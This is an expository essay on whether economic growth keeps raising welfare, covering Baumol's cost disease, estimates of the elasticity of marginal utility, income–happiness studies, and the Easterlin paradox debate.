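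If people keep choosing human work, measured growth could slow even though they still want more. The economist William Baumol described the mechanism in 1967. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, while a factory worker now produces far more. Barbers' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or too few people would become barbers. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and if customers keep buying them, they take up a larger share of spending.

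An economy's growth is the average of its sectors' growth, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year in manufacturing and 0.5 percent in services. If each sector accounts for half of spending, overall productivity grows by 1.75 percent. If services expand to 80 percent, it grows by only 1 percent, although neither sector has slowed. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

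Rich countries have shifted heavily towards services. The Bundesbank's *Sectoral structural change and its impact on productivity growth* (2026) puts services at about 81 percent of the value produced in the United States in 2020, and industry at about 18 percent. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* reports a further shift within services. Jobs in health and social care have grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023, and are approaching 14 to 15 percent of all jobs. Haver Analytics attributes most of this growth to ageing populations and backlogs from long COVID.

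In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) measured how the shift between industries affected growth in American total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Productivity grew by 0.57 percent a year between 1949 and 2019. If each of 63 industries had kept its early postwar share of the economy, it would have grown by 0.81 percent a year and been 18 percent higher by 2019. The shift therefore slowed productivity growth by 0.24 percentage points a year. This slowdown peaked at 0.48 points in the 1980s and was only 0.13 in the 2010s.

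They expect the effect to be smaller in future. Goods production has already shrunk to about a fifth of the economy, so little is left to move out of it. They also find that households switch from slow-improving services to fast-improving ones as the relative price of the slow-improving ones rises. That finding might not apply to services that people buy because a human provides them.

Services are not inherently slow to improve. Information and communication and professional services had the fastest productivity growth of any industries across OECD countries in 2024, according to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment*. AI could widen the productivity gap between these services and manual work. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points to annual American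 productivity growth over the next decade, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services. Cost disease reduces this overall gain only slightly if buyers readily switch between sectors, or if workers and capital can move freely.

A new good can also slow measured growth while making people better off. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, with output rising by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 percent a year. Once quartets take half of all spending, GDP grows by 3 percent, and when they take 90 percent it grows by 1.4 percent. People have as much food as they would have had without the quartets, and they have music too. They have nearly enough food but would gladly pay for more music, so the slow growth does not mean that their wants in general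 are satiated.

Trammell gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches or the human touch, will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. This is his rough judgement, not the output of a model. He points out that a government could remove some of these limits by banning paid human work and beach rentals. Measured growth could then take off, but people would lose things they valued.

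## How fast the value of extra income falls

An extra dollar is worth more to someone living on $10,000 a year than to someone living on $100,000. Economists usually describe how quickly its value falls with the formula

marginal utility = c^(−η)

where c is consumption, or income if people spend all of it, and η is the elasticity of marginal utility. If η is 1, the dollar is worth ten times as much to the poorer person. If η is 2, it is worth a hundred times as much.

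The total gain from a rise in income is the sum of the marginal utility of each added dollar. The table shows this total for a person whose income starts at 1, with utility scaled so that marginal utility at that income is 1.

| η | Value of an extra dollar at 10 times the income | Gain from the first doubling | Gain from a 10-fold rise | Gain from a 100-fold rise | All possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
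| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 18 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.3 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 1.26 | 0.055 | 0.63 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.85 |
| 1.5 | 0.032 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |

When η is below 1, each doubling of income adds more utility than the last. When η is exactly 1, each doubling adds the same amount. When η is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and the total gain can never exceed 1/(η − 1).

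The value of 1.26 for η comes from *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007). With this η, utility can rise by at most 1/0.26, or 3.85 units. The first doubling of income adds 0.63 units, and each later doubling adds about 16 percent less than the one before. Utility never reaches the limit, but at 7,000 times the starting income an extra dollar adds only about one seventy-thousandth of what it added at the start.

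That ceiling is very high. Income has to rise about 14-fold to achieve half of the possible gain and about 7,000-fold to achieve nine-tenths of it, which would take roughly 135 and 450 years at 2 percent annual growth. If η were 1.02, half of the possible gain would require a quadrillion-fold rise in income, so the ceiling would make no practical difference. Over the next century, whether η is close to 1 or close to 2 matters more than whether it is above or below 1.

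### Four ways to estimate η

Researchers cannot observe marginal utility, so they infer it from how happy people say they are, what risks they take, how they save, and how governments tax them.

Layard and his co-authors estimated η from reported happiness in six large surveys, which covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 and provided about 212,000 responses from people aged 30 to 55. They found the η that best fitted the relation between household income and happiness, after allowing for age, sex, education, marriage, employment, country and year. Estimates from the individual surveys ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37.

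The agreement between such different surveys is impressive, but the results from four of the six, taken alone, are consistent with a value of 1, so the case for a utility ceiling depends a good deal on pooling them. Layard and colleagues also dropped the 5 percent of people whose incomes were most unusually high for their circumstances and the 5 percent whose incomes were most unusually low, because they thought many of these figures were errors or temporary. Because of these exclusions, their estimate provides little evidence about the very rich.

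Attitudes to risk depend on η because the faster a person's marginal utility falls, the more a pay cut hurts them compared with how much an equal rise helps. Suppose a coin toss will either double a person's income or take away part of it. Someone with an η of 1 would accept the bet if the possible loss were no more than half their income. With an η of 2 the limit would be a third, and with an η of 10 only 7 percent. Estimates of η based on real choices vary widely. Layard and his co-authors cite a study of game shows in which contestants behaved almost as if η were zero, and a study of insurance in which it was above 10.

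*People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) collects 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies of consumption and asset returns. The average estimate is 23, but the median is below 4. The paper finds that researchers tend not to publish estimates that are statistically insignificant or have the wrong sign, which exaggerates the average about sevenfold. Corrected for this, the average is about 1 in economics journals and between 2 and 7 in finance journals. The remaining gap presumably reflects differences in data and models.

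Saving decisions offer a third way to estimate how fast marginal utility falls. When interest rates rise, people can consume more in total by waiting, but someone whose marginal utility falls quickly will not wait much, because they dislike having little now and a lot later. In the standard model, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate raises yearly consumption growth by 1/η percentage points. Havranek (2013) gathered 2,735 estimates of this response from 169 studies and again found strong publication bias. The corrected average for households that own assets was 0.3 to 0.4, which implies an η of about 2.5 to 3.3. The corrected average for estimates from national statistics was zero, which would make η infinite. More likely, many people cannot borrow freely, have settled habits, or pay little attention to interest rates, so estimates based on saving may overstate how fast marginal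 utility falls.

The fourth method starts from tax schedules and assumes that governments want every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. If η is 1, this means taking the same percentage from everyone. If η is higher, the rich have to pay a larger percentage. The assumption leads to a simple formula:

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

For a taxpayer who pays 20 percent of their income in tax and 30 percent on the last pound, this method gives an η of 1.6. But politicians also worry about incentives, lobbying and the next election when they set taxes, so the estimate reflects those concerns as well as η.

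*Non identical quadruplets* (2015) combined several kinds of British evidence and estimated the elasticity at 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1, the value the British Treasury was using at the time. Combining methods makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* explicitly assumes that people dislike an uneven spread of consumption equally, whether it is across individuals, across time or across possible outcomes of a gamble. The corrected averages cast doubt on this assumption, since they are about 1 for risk in economics journals and about 3 for saving.

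Most of these results are at or above 1, and values between 1 and 2 fit the happiness and tax evidence best. If the formula holds at every income, utility probably has a ceiling. But no survey covers a 7,000-fold range of incomes, so the ceiling is an extrapolation. The happiness surveys also compare people who can buy mostly the same goods, so they don't measure whatever growth adds through new inventions.

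### The happiness plateau

A popular alternative to this smooth decline is that money stops mattering at a fairly ordinary income. The best-known evidence is a 2010 analysis by psychologist Daniel Kahneman and economist Angus Deaton of more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. People with higher incomes rated their lives more highly at every level of income the survey could distinguish. But emotional well-being, which the survey measured with yes-or-no questions about the previous day's feelings, stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year.

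In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. He used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good", and collected 1,725,994 reports. Average feelings rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it.

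Killingsworth thought the yes-or-no questions might have produced the earlier plateau. More than 70 percent of the poorest people's answers were already the most positive available, as were well over 80 percent of richer people's answers. Someone who moved from contented to delighted would have answered "yes" both times. On the continuous scale, only 5.5 percent of answers were at the top. His own sample had a different weakness, because it consisted of volunteers rather than people selected to represent the country. But their incomes closely matched the national distribution, and their life satisfaction rose with income as representative surveys usually find.

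Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they concluded that the 2010 questions could not distinguish degrees of happiness and so mostly picked up unhappiness, while the 2021 analysis used averages, which hid changes in the spread of happiness as incomes rose. They found a plateau only among the least happy 20 percent. This group's happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then stopped rising, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Among people in the middle of the happiness range, it kept rising steadily, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000. Deaton took no part, and Killingsworth and colleagues asked readers not to assume that he agreed.

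This is good evidence against a general plateau at $75,000, but what money can do for some people may still be limited. A higher salary can remove the worry about rent, but it may do little for grief or depression.

Even without a plateau, the value of each extra dollar falls steeply. The textbook *Wellbeing* shows that if happiness rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, marginal utility is inversely proportional to income, which means that η is 1. Killingsworth told Nautilus in *Does more money make us happier* that for most people a 10 percent rise goes with the same increase in happiness at any income. That is $2,000 for someone on $20,000 and $20,000 for someone on $200,000, so an extra dollar adds a tenth as much happiness for the richer person. Income is also only weakly related to happiness. It explained less than 1 percent of the differences in how people felt from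 moment to moment and about 3 percent of the differences in life satisfaction.

Killingsworth's straight line is hard to reconcile with an η of 1.26. At that value, going from $80,000 to $320,000 should raise happiness about 30 percent less than going from $20,000 to $80,000. He found practically no difference between the slopes below and above $80,000. The two studies used different questions and different groups of people, but nobody has fully explained the disagreement, so it remains unclear whether reported happiness among ordinary earners curves towards a ceiling.

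Few surveys reach the very rich. In 2024 Killingsworth compared his sample with two wealthy groups from earlier studies, millionaires from around the world and people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people on low incomes averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, while the wealthy groups averaged close to 6. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times as large as the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

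The largest surveys of millionaires show much smaller differences in satisfaction among them. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) analysed one survey of 2,129 people worth at least $1.5 million and another of 2,026 people worth at least $1 million, each covering 17 countries. In the first, people with $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than people with $1.5 million to $2.9 million. Those with $8 million or more were slightly more satisfied, but average scores across all wealth groups ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7. In the second survey, a difference appeared only above $10 million.

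Money might add very little satisfaction at that level, or people who already score nearly 6 on a seven-point scale might have too little room to report an increase. The large gap between millionaires and everyone else is also difficult to attribute to income, because the median millionaire in these surveys earned between $100,000 and $150,000 a year, less than many people in Killingsworth's ordinary sample. Savings may provide security that a salary does not, or the people who become millionaires and answer surveys may be unusually satisfied anyway. There is even less evidence about people on the Forbes list, since the one such study that Donnelly and colleagues describe covered 49 people in the 1980s.

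Comparisons between countries show no sign of a plateau either. In *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) tested claims that money stops mattering once a country's income per person passes a threshold, often put at $15,000, and concluded that if a satiation point exists, we have yet to reach it. Across 155 countries in the Gallup World Poll, the slope of life ratings against the logarithm of income was 0.25 below $15,000 and 0.67 above it. Some of their smaller surveys were too imprecise to settle the question, but none clearly supported a threshold.

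A line that gets steeper against the logarithm of income would, taken literally, mean an η below 1 and no ceiling. But richer countries also tend to have better hospitals, less corruption and safer streets, and a comparison of national averages counts the effects of all of these as effects of income. It also cannot show whether a country's people become happier as its economy grows, because that requires data over time.

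### What a happiness scale can show

All of this evidence relies on each step on a happiness scale representing the same change in happiness. The economist Andrew Oswald pointed out in 2008 that this might not be true. If happiness rises by the same amount with every extra $10,000, but people are reluctant to give themselves a 9 or a 10, their answers will level off as income rises even though their happiness does not. A survey measures only the combined effect of income on happiness and of happiness on the answer.

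The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang took the objection further in 2019. People who tick the same box can differ greatly in how happy they are, and researchers can't tell by how much from the survey. Extra income could therefore add a lot to average happiness even if the share of people who call themselves "happy" is only slightly higher among high earners, at 65 percent, than among middle earners, at 60 percent. This would happen if many of the happy high earners were ecstatic and the happy middle earners were only just content. Bond and Lang showed that some relabelling of the scale can reverse almost any finding from such surveys, unless researchers make strong assumptions about how happiness varies among people who give the same answer.

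One reply uses response times. People who are clearly happy say so faster than people near the borderline. If many of the rich people who answer "happy" were in fact ecstatic, many of their answers should be unusually fast. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) applied this idea in *Time is Knowledge* to 3,743 Americans who had said online whether they were "rather happy" or "rather unhappy". They compared people on middle incomes with a mix of people on low and high incomes. If extra income matters less as people get richer, the middle group should be happier on average than a mix with the same average income. The data were consistent with this and clearly rejected the possibility that extra income matters more as people get richer.

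The test has only three income groups and does not adjust for differences in age, health or family. It also assumes that the link between happiness and speed is the same in each group. Even if none of these limitations affects the result, it only supports an η above zero. It cannot distinguish 0.5, which implies no ceiling, from 2, which implies a low one.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked 1,127 British and American respondents to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then move sliders to show how far apart the numbers were in their minds. The researchers scored the results from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole distance. The average was about 0.17, and over a third of the respondents who passed the study's checks said they had meant the steps to be equal.

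They then reran the regressions in 73 published papers on well-being, which contain more than 28,000 estimates. About 60 percent of the estimates could change sign under some relabelling of the scale. When they allowed only relabellings about as uneven as the ones people reported, the figure fell to 25 percent. Practically none of the statistically significant estimates on which the papers based their conclusions changed sign. So the finding that richer people are happier is fairly safe from Bond and Lang's objection.

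Estimates of the curve's shape are less reliable. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that even mild unevenness could substantially change the relative sizes of effects, such as those of unemployment and income. An estimate of η also depends on relative sizes, because it compares the effect of an extra dollar at high and low incomes.

The damage may still be limited, because in Layard's surveys doubling a household's income went with a rise of only about 0.2 to 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the steps of the scale change size gradually, they will be nearly equal over such a short stretch. To check whether the steps differ in size, Layard and colleagues measured how much the same German respondents' answers varied from year to year. Answers varied less near the top, which they took as a sign that each step there covers a larger difference in true happiness. Correcting for this lowered their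 estimate of η only from 1.26 to 1.24.

That argument does not extend to very large increases in income. If each doubling adds 0.4 points, someone who now scores 7 would reach the maximum of 10 after their income had risen about 180-fold. They could not report any further improvement, even if they felt it. Scores on a bounded scale must eventually level off, so they cannot show whether utility does.

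### Whether money causes the happiness

A link between income and happiness does not prove that money makes people happier. Cheerful people may earn more, and good health may improve both pay and mood. Following the same people over time reduces this problem by removing the effect of stable differences in personality. When Layard and his co-authors did this, the slope relating happiness to income fell by about a third in Germany and somewhat less in Britain. They attributed at least some of the fall to errors in reported income, which matter more when researchers look at changes. The method also does not separate the effect of higher income from other changes that come with it, such as the self-respect a promotion can bring.

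Lotteries come closer to an experiment because luck decides who wins. Donnelly and her co-authors mention two early studies. A 1978 study compared 22 people who had won about $480,000 on average with people from the same areas and found that the winners were no happier. With so few winners, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In 2007, Gardner and Oswald published a study that followed 137 people who had won about $200,000 on average. These winners were under more stress in the year of the win, but their psychological well-being had improved slightly two years later.

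A much larger and more informative Swedish study, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, 2020), surveyed lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. People who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect had not faded after more than a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. At least part of the link between money and life satisfaction therefore seems to be causal, even in a rich country with a generous welfare state.

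Cash transfers can also test whether the same sum does more for poorer people. *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn, 2022) studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors, and compared them with people who received nothing. The money made recipients happier. The gain was about three times as large in the poorer countries as in the richer ones, and was detectable in households with incomes up to $123,000.

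This is the most direct evidence that the value of extra money falls but does not reach zero at an ordinary income. It is too imprecise to give a value of η, and it concerns a single windfall. A permanent rise in income might have a larger effect because it lasts, or a smaller one because people get used to it.

### How much money people say they want

Another approach is to ask people how much money would be enough. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), the psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked nearly 8,000 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose a lottery prize to go with it. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the chance of winning each was the same. In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. A minority in every country chose $100 billion.

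These answers conflict with the formula at the start of this section, which implies that people would always take the largest prize, whatever the value of η, because more money is always better and the larger prize costs nothing. People who stop at $10 million are behaving as if they had a bliss point, but they may instead expect great wealth to bring problems, such as kidnappers, resentful friends or constant requests for help, or they may not want to seem greedy in a survey. The prizes were also hypothetical, so someone who turned down a billion dollars in the survey might still accept it if the offer were real.

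Even if people meant what they said, most are a long way from their limit. $10 million invested at 4 percent after inflation yields $400,000 a year, nearly thirty times the world's average output per person. If incomes grew by 2 percent a year, the average would take about 170 years to reach $400,000.

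## Whether economic growth makes countries happier

In 1974, the American economist Richard Easterlin first asked whether countries become happier as their economies grow. Only the United States then had surveys going back far enough to tell. Incomes there had grown since the Second World War, but happiness had risen and then fallen, with little sign of an overall trend.

*The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2020) states that at any one time, richer people and countries are happier than poorer ones, but the long-term growth rates of happiness and income are not significantly related. Happiness here means how people rate their lives as a whole, usually on a scale of ten or eleven steps, and a country's income means its GDP per person, adjusted for inflation.

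The Easterlin paradox can hold even if happiness is rising. If every country gained half a point over thirty years, whether its economy grew by 1 percent a year or by 6, something other than growth would probably explain the gain. The test is therefore whether happiness rises more in countries that grow faster.

### Separating trends from business cycles

Everyone in this debate agrees that happiness falls in recessions. During the recession of 2007 to 2009, American happiness dropped to the lowest level surveys had recorded, then recovered with the economy. A researcher whose data ran only from the bottom of a recession to the top of the next boom would see income and happiness rising together, even if happiness had only returned to its old level.

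Easterlin and O'Connor therefore use happiness scores that span at least 12 years. They fit a straight line to each country's scores to estimate the average change per year. They then check whether happiness rose faster in countries where GDP per person grew faster over the same years.

Countries that left communism need separate treatment. Their economies collapsed around 1990, and in 13 of them the surveys began near the low point or after it, so the data cover only the recovery. The table gives the average trends in the two collections of surveys that Easterlin and O'Connor use. The World and European Values Surveys cover 1981 to 2019 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the Gallup World Poll covers 2005 to 2019 on a scale from 0 to 10.

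| Survey and group | Countries | Yearly growth of GDP per person | Change in happiness per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values Surveys: developed | 23 | 2.3% | +0.02 |
| Values Surveys: less developed | 21 | 4.2% | +0.24 |
| Values Surveys: ex-communist or China, full cycle | 10 | 2.9% | +0.36 |
| Values Surveys: ex-communist, recovery only | 13 | 5.1% | +0.92 |
| Gallup: developed | 25 | 1.7% | −0.08 |
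| Gallup: less developed | 71 | 3.2% | +0.06 |
| Gallup: ex-communist or China | 27 | 4.5% | +0.54 |

The 13 countries in recovery had both the fastest growth and by far the largest gains in happiness, so including them in the sample makes growth appear to raise happiness. But among those 13, the countries that grew fastest did not have the largest gains, so Easterlin and O'Connor attribute the gains to something the countries shared.

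Among the less developed countries in the Values Surveys, faster growth did not bring larger gains in life satisfaction, and Gallup's much bigger sample of poorer countries shows hardly any gain at all. These results do not support the surveys' apparent pattern, in which growth helps poor countries and stops helping rich ones, as it would if people in rich countries were close to satiation. China's GDP per person grew by 6.2 percent a year between 1990 and 2018, and life satisfaction there barely changed. Mexico's grew by only 0.9 percent a year from 1981 to 2018, but its satisfaction rose. O'Connor (2026) reports in *The Easterlin Paradox* that average satisfaction in Nigeria, the poorest country in the Values Surveys sample, declined between 1990 and 2012 while GDP per person more than quintupled.

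### A hundred years or a thousand

Easterlin and O'Connor's preferred test excludes countries whose data cover only an economic recovery. In the 54 remaining countries in the Values Surveys, each extra percentage point of annual growth was associated with an extra 0.001 points of happiness per year. At that rate, a country growing one percentage point faster would take 1,000 years to gain one extra point of happiness. Based on Gallup data for 96 countries, it would take about 500 years. Neither association is statistically distinguishable from zero.

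In his August 2026 restatement, O'Connor says that even on the largest estimate, one more percentage point of growth would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. That estimate comes from Gallup's group of ex-communist countries, which the preferred test excludes.

All these numbers sound tiny, partly because one percentage point of growth is a small change. A country would need about 70 years of such extra growth to become twice as rich as it would otherwise have been. *Does economic growth improve well-being?*, an analysis by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, therefore converts the results into points of happiness per doubling of income. The 1,000-year estimate becomes 0.07 points and the 500-year estimate 0.17. When researchers compare countries in the same year, those with twice the income score about 0.5 points higher on average on Gallup's scale.

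By the same conversion, O'Connor's 100-year figure is about 0.7 points per doubling. That is more than the comparison between rich and poor countries would predict, so an effect of that size would mean there is no paradox. The evidence for a weak link comes from the smaller estimates, but even those are not negligible. For comparison, Founders Pledge notes that a cash gift large enough to double a poor person's income raises the recipient's life satisfaction by about 0.2 points, or about 0.14 points averaged over the household.

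### Objections and replies

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers have been the most persistent critics of the Easterlin paradox. In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), they examined surveys spanning several decades and found that happiness rose as countries' economies grew. In a later Brookings op-ed, *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox, Again*, Wolfers added that life satisfaction had risen between 1973 and 2007 in all but one (Belgium) of the nine countries that the Eurobarometer, a regular European survey, had covered from its start.

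Results like this prove little on their own. O'Connor, writing about other single-country studies, points out that GDP generally grows over the long run, so it will rise alongside happiness wherever happiness rises, whatever the cause. He wants researchers to compare trends across countries instead.

Easterlin and O'Connor argue that the critics use periods that are too short. They say that Stevenson and Wolfers, in later work with Daniel Sacks, left out an available round of the World Values Survey and split the European data into ten-year periods, which would mostly reflect booms and recessions. In *Paradox Lost?* (2016), Easterlin argued that mixing such short-term changes with long-term trends is enough to turn a flat relationship into a positive one. Wolfers partly answers this in the op-ed. He compared each country's first and last World Values Surveys, typically 18 years apart, and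 still found that satisfaction rose more where GDP had grown more.

He also complains that Easterlin's earlier work combined surveys with different questions, such as one about happiness in the United States and one about "circumstances at home" in Japan. This matters less for the 2020 study, which uses a single question in each of its two tests. But in some rounds of the Values Surveys, a question about money came just before the one about life in general, which tends to lower the answers, and Easterlin and O'Connor had to adjust for that.

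The strongest objection is that failing to find a relationship in noisy data doesn't show that there is none. Wolfers compares Easterlin to someone who flips a coin three times, gets three heads and concludes that the coin must be fair because three flips can't prove it biased.

The published standard errors show how noisy the data are. In the Values Surveys, the 95 percent range runs from a loss of about 0.2 points per doubling of income to a gain of about 0.3. In the Gallup data, it runs from a loss of about 0.2 to a gain of nearly 0.6. The Gallup results are therefore consistent with no effect, and also with the full 0.5 points per doubling found when comparing countries at one time. The Values Surveys probably rule out an effect that large, but not one half the size. Some national trends are also hard to believe. For example, three surveys in Pakistan imply that satisfaction there rose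 by about three points between 2001 and 2018.

With so few countries, small choices change the estimate. Easterlin and O'Connor class China as a transition economy and exclude it from their preferred Gallup test. Founders Pledge argues that India also moved gradually away from socialism, and finds that excluding it too raises the estimate to 0.3 points per doubling. Using scores from 2020 instead of 2019 has the same effect, although the first year of the pandemic is an odd endpoint for a long-term trend. Including all the transition countries raises the estimate to 0.4.

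In *Explaining Happiness Trends in Europe by Welfare Policies and Economic Growth*, Welsch (2024) reanalysed data that Easterlin and O'Connor had collected on ten European countries over 36 years. They had found that happiness rose where the welfare state became more generous and had no significant relation to growth. Welsch noticed that countries with low satisfaction at the start, such as Italy and France, had gained the most, while Denmark and Sweden had started high and slipped. When he allowed for each country's starting point, the estimated effect of growth hardly changed, from 0.29 to 0.30, but it became marginally significant because the estimate was much more precise. It implies that the fastest-growing country gained about 0.26 points more than the slowest, or roughly half a point per doubling of income.

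Ten countries is a small sample, and part of the catching-up may be measurement error, because if a country's first survey came out too low, its later gain will look too large. Still, Welsch's result and Easterlin's come from the same data, and they differ mainly in how much noise each analysis removes. The long-run effect of growth on reported happiness may well be smaller than the gap between rich and poor countries suggests, but these data are too limited to show that it is zero.

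### Feeling no better, or marking more strictly

In the richest countries, reported happiness has not kept up with income. Easterlin's main explanation is that people compare themselves with others, so when everyone's income rises, the standard each person has to meet rises too. Growth may also have side effects, such as pollution, congestion or lost jobs. In China in the 1990s, happiness fell as unemployment rose and the social safety net broke down, and it recovered after the government reduced unemployment and strengthened the safety net.

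People in rich countries are happier than people in poor ones, though, which would not be expected if people judged their lives only against their neighbours'. Easterlin argues that this is because the countries that industrialised first were also the first to adopt policies that make people happier, such as social insurance. These policies did not require great wealth. Germany began its social insurance in the 1880s, when its GDP per person was below $4,000 in 2011 dollars, and Costa Rica adopted similar policies in the 1940s at around $3,000. Policy could therefore explain why rich countries are happier without income being the cause, but this is hard to test against the simpler possibility that income helped.

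People in rich countries may feel no better than their grandparents did, or they may feel better but rate their lives more strictly. Psychologists call the first possibility the hedonic treadmill, in which people get used to what they have, their aspirations rise, and they end up feeling as they did before. The second is called rescaling. A family in 1960 might have rated life in an unheated house at 7, and their grandchildren might give the same rating to life in a warm one. The grandchildren may take the warmth for granted and feel no happier, or they may feel happier but know of so many better lives that theirs does not seem to deserve more than a 7.

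Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, express the difference in two formulas. In a slightly simplified notation, c is a person's living standard and s is the standard they judge it by:

treadmill: score = report(feeling(c, s))

rescaling: score = report(feeling(c), s)

A higher s changes how people feel under the treadmill explanation, but under rescaling it changes only the number they choose to describe the feeling. In both cases, the score can stay flat while c and s rise together.

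### Reconstructing fifty years of American happiness

Prati and Senik asked how American happiness would have changed over time if rescaling were the whole explanation. They used polls that the public-opinion researcher Hadley Cantril started in 1959 and Gallup continued until 2008. The pollsters asked people to picture a ladder numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible life, and to say which step they stood on now and which they had stood on five years earlier.

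The average score for the present was 6.58 in 1959 and 7.28 in 2008. Even that modest rise is doubtful, because the scores jumped when the pollsters switched from one survey series to another and show no clear trend within each series. Yet in every survey people rated their lives five years earlier lower than their present lives, by 0.74 points on average. If their lives had really improved that much every five years, the average American would have passed the top of the ladder in the 1980s.

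The calculation starts from a gap between two surveys. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58. In 1964, a new sample rated their lives five years earlier at only 5.92. Some of that gap may come from faulty memory, so Prati and Senik measured memory error over a period too short for people's standards to change. In January 2024 they asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives, and two weeks later they asked the same people to rate their lives at the time of the first survey. The remembered scores were 0.12 points too low on average.

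Adding 0.12 to the remembered score of 5.92 gives 6.04. If the rest of the gap is due to rescaling, a life that people rated 6.58 in 1959 would have been rated only 6.04 five years later. Prati and Senik therefore have to make an assumption about how the ladder changed in order to compare the two years.

If the worst possible life stayed as bad as before while the best possible life improved, the ladder stretched, and each step covers 6.58/6.04, or about 1.09, times as much as it used to. The 1964 score for the present, 6.81, then equals 7.4 on the 1959 ladder. If the whole ladder instead moved up without stretching, each step is 0.54 points higher than before, and 6.81 again equals about 7.4.

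Prati and Senik group the polls into ten five-year periods and repeat this step from each period to the next. The two assumptions give similar answers at first but diverge over time, because stretches multiply while shifts only add. If the ladder stretched, the average American's happiness in 2008 was 17.2 on the 1959 ladder, about two and a half times the starting level. If it shifted, happiness roughly doubled, to between 12 and 13. GDP per person almost tripled over the same period.

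Under the second result, the ladder would have moved up by 5.57 points, so the worst life Americans could imagine in 2008 would have been nearly as good as the average American life in 1959. Prati and Senik concede that a pure shift may not be very plausible.

Both results depend heavily on the memory correction, because any error in it enters the calculation nine times. Prati and Senik tried corrections of up to 0.6 points and still found a rise, but a correction of about 0.75 points would eliminate it.

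They assume that people misremember by the same amount on average however far back they look. To test this, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their past incomes, and the average error was no different after two years than after one. But Easterlin was describing a different error. He thought that when people try to recall how happy they were, they instead recall how they lived and judge it by today's standards. Someone who remembers a cold house would then give the past a low score even if they had been content there. Income brackets cannot reveal this error, and neither can a gap of two weeks, since hardly anyone's way of life changes in that time.

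Prati and Senik accept that the treadmill and rescaling fit the same answers equally well. They warn against concluding either that American happiness more than doubled or that it stayed flat, and guess that "the truth is likely to be in the middle". If both processes are at work, Americans did become happier, but by less than the reconstruction suggests.

Other evidence makes it likely that at least some rescaling happens. In the same American panel, 42 percent of people said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years before, and 20 percent said it was lower. Half said their idea of the worst possible life had not changed, which fits a stretching ladder better than a shifting one.

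In a more striking case, Ukrainians rated their lives about the same on average in 2023, after the Russian invasion, as they had in 2018. But when Gallup asked them in 2023 to rate their lives five years earlier, they gave much higher scores than they had given at the time. Correcting for this, Prati and Senik estimate that happiness fell by about two steps of the ladder. The war may have made people remember peacetime as better than it was, but it is more plausible that their standard for a good life had fallen than that they felt as well as before.

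### Why people keep buying

Between 1959 and 2008, Americans' happiness scores hardly moved, while consumer spending per person grew about as fast as GDP per person. Whichever explanation for the flat scores is right, they are poor evidence that demand is close to saturation.

If rescaling explains the flat scores, the spending makes sense, because people bought more and their lives improved. The treadmill also gives people a reason to keep spending. Suppose happiness depends on the ratio of a household's living standard to the standard it has come to expect. If both double, the household feels as it did before, but a further 10 percent rise in its living standard would please it as much as the same percentage rise would have at the start. If it stopped raising its spending while its expectations kept rising, it would feel worse every year.

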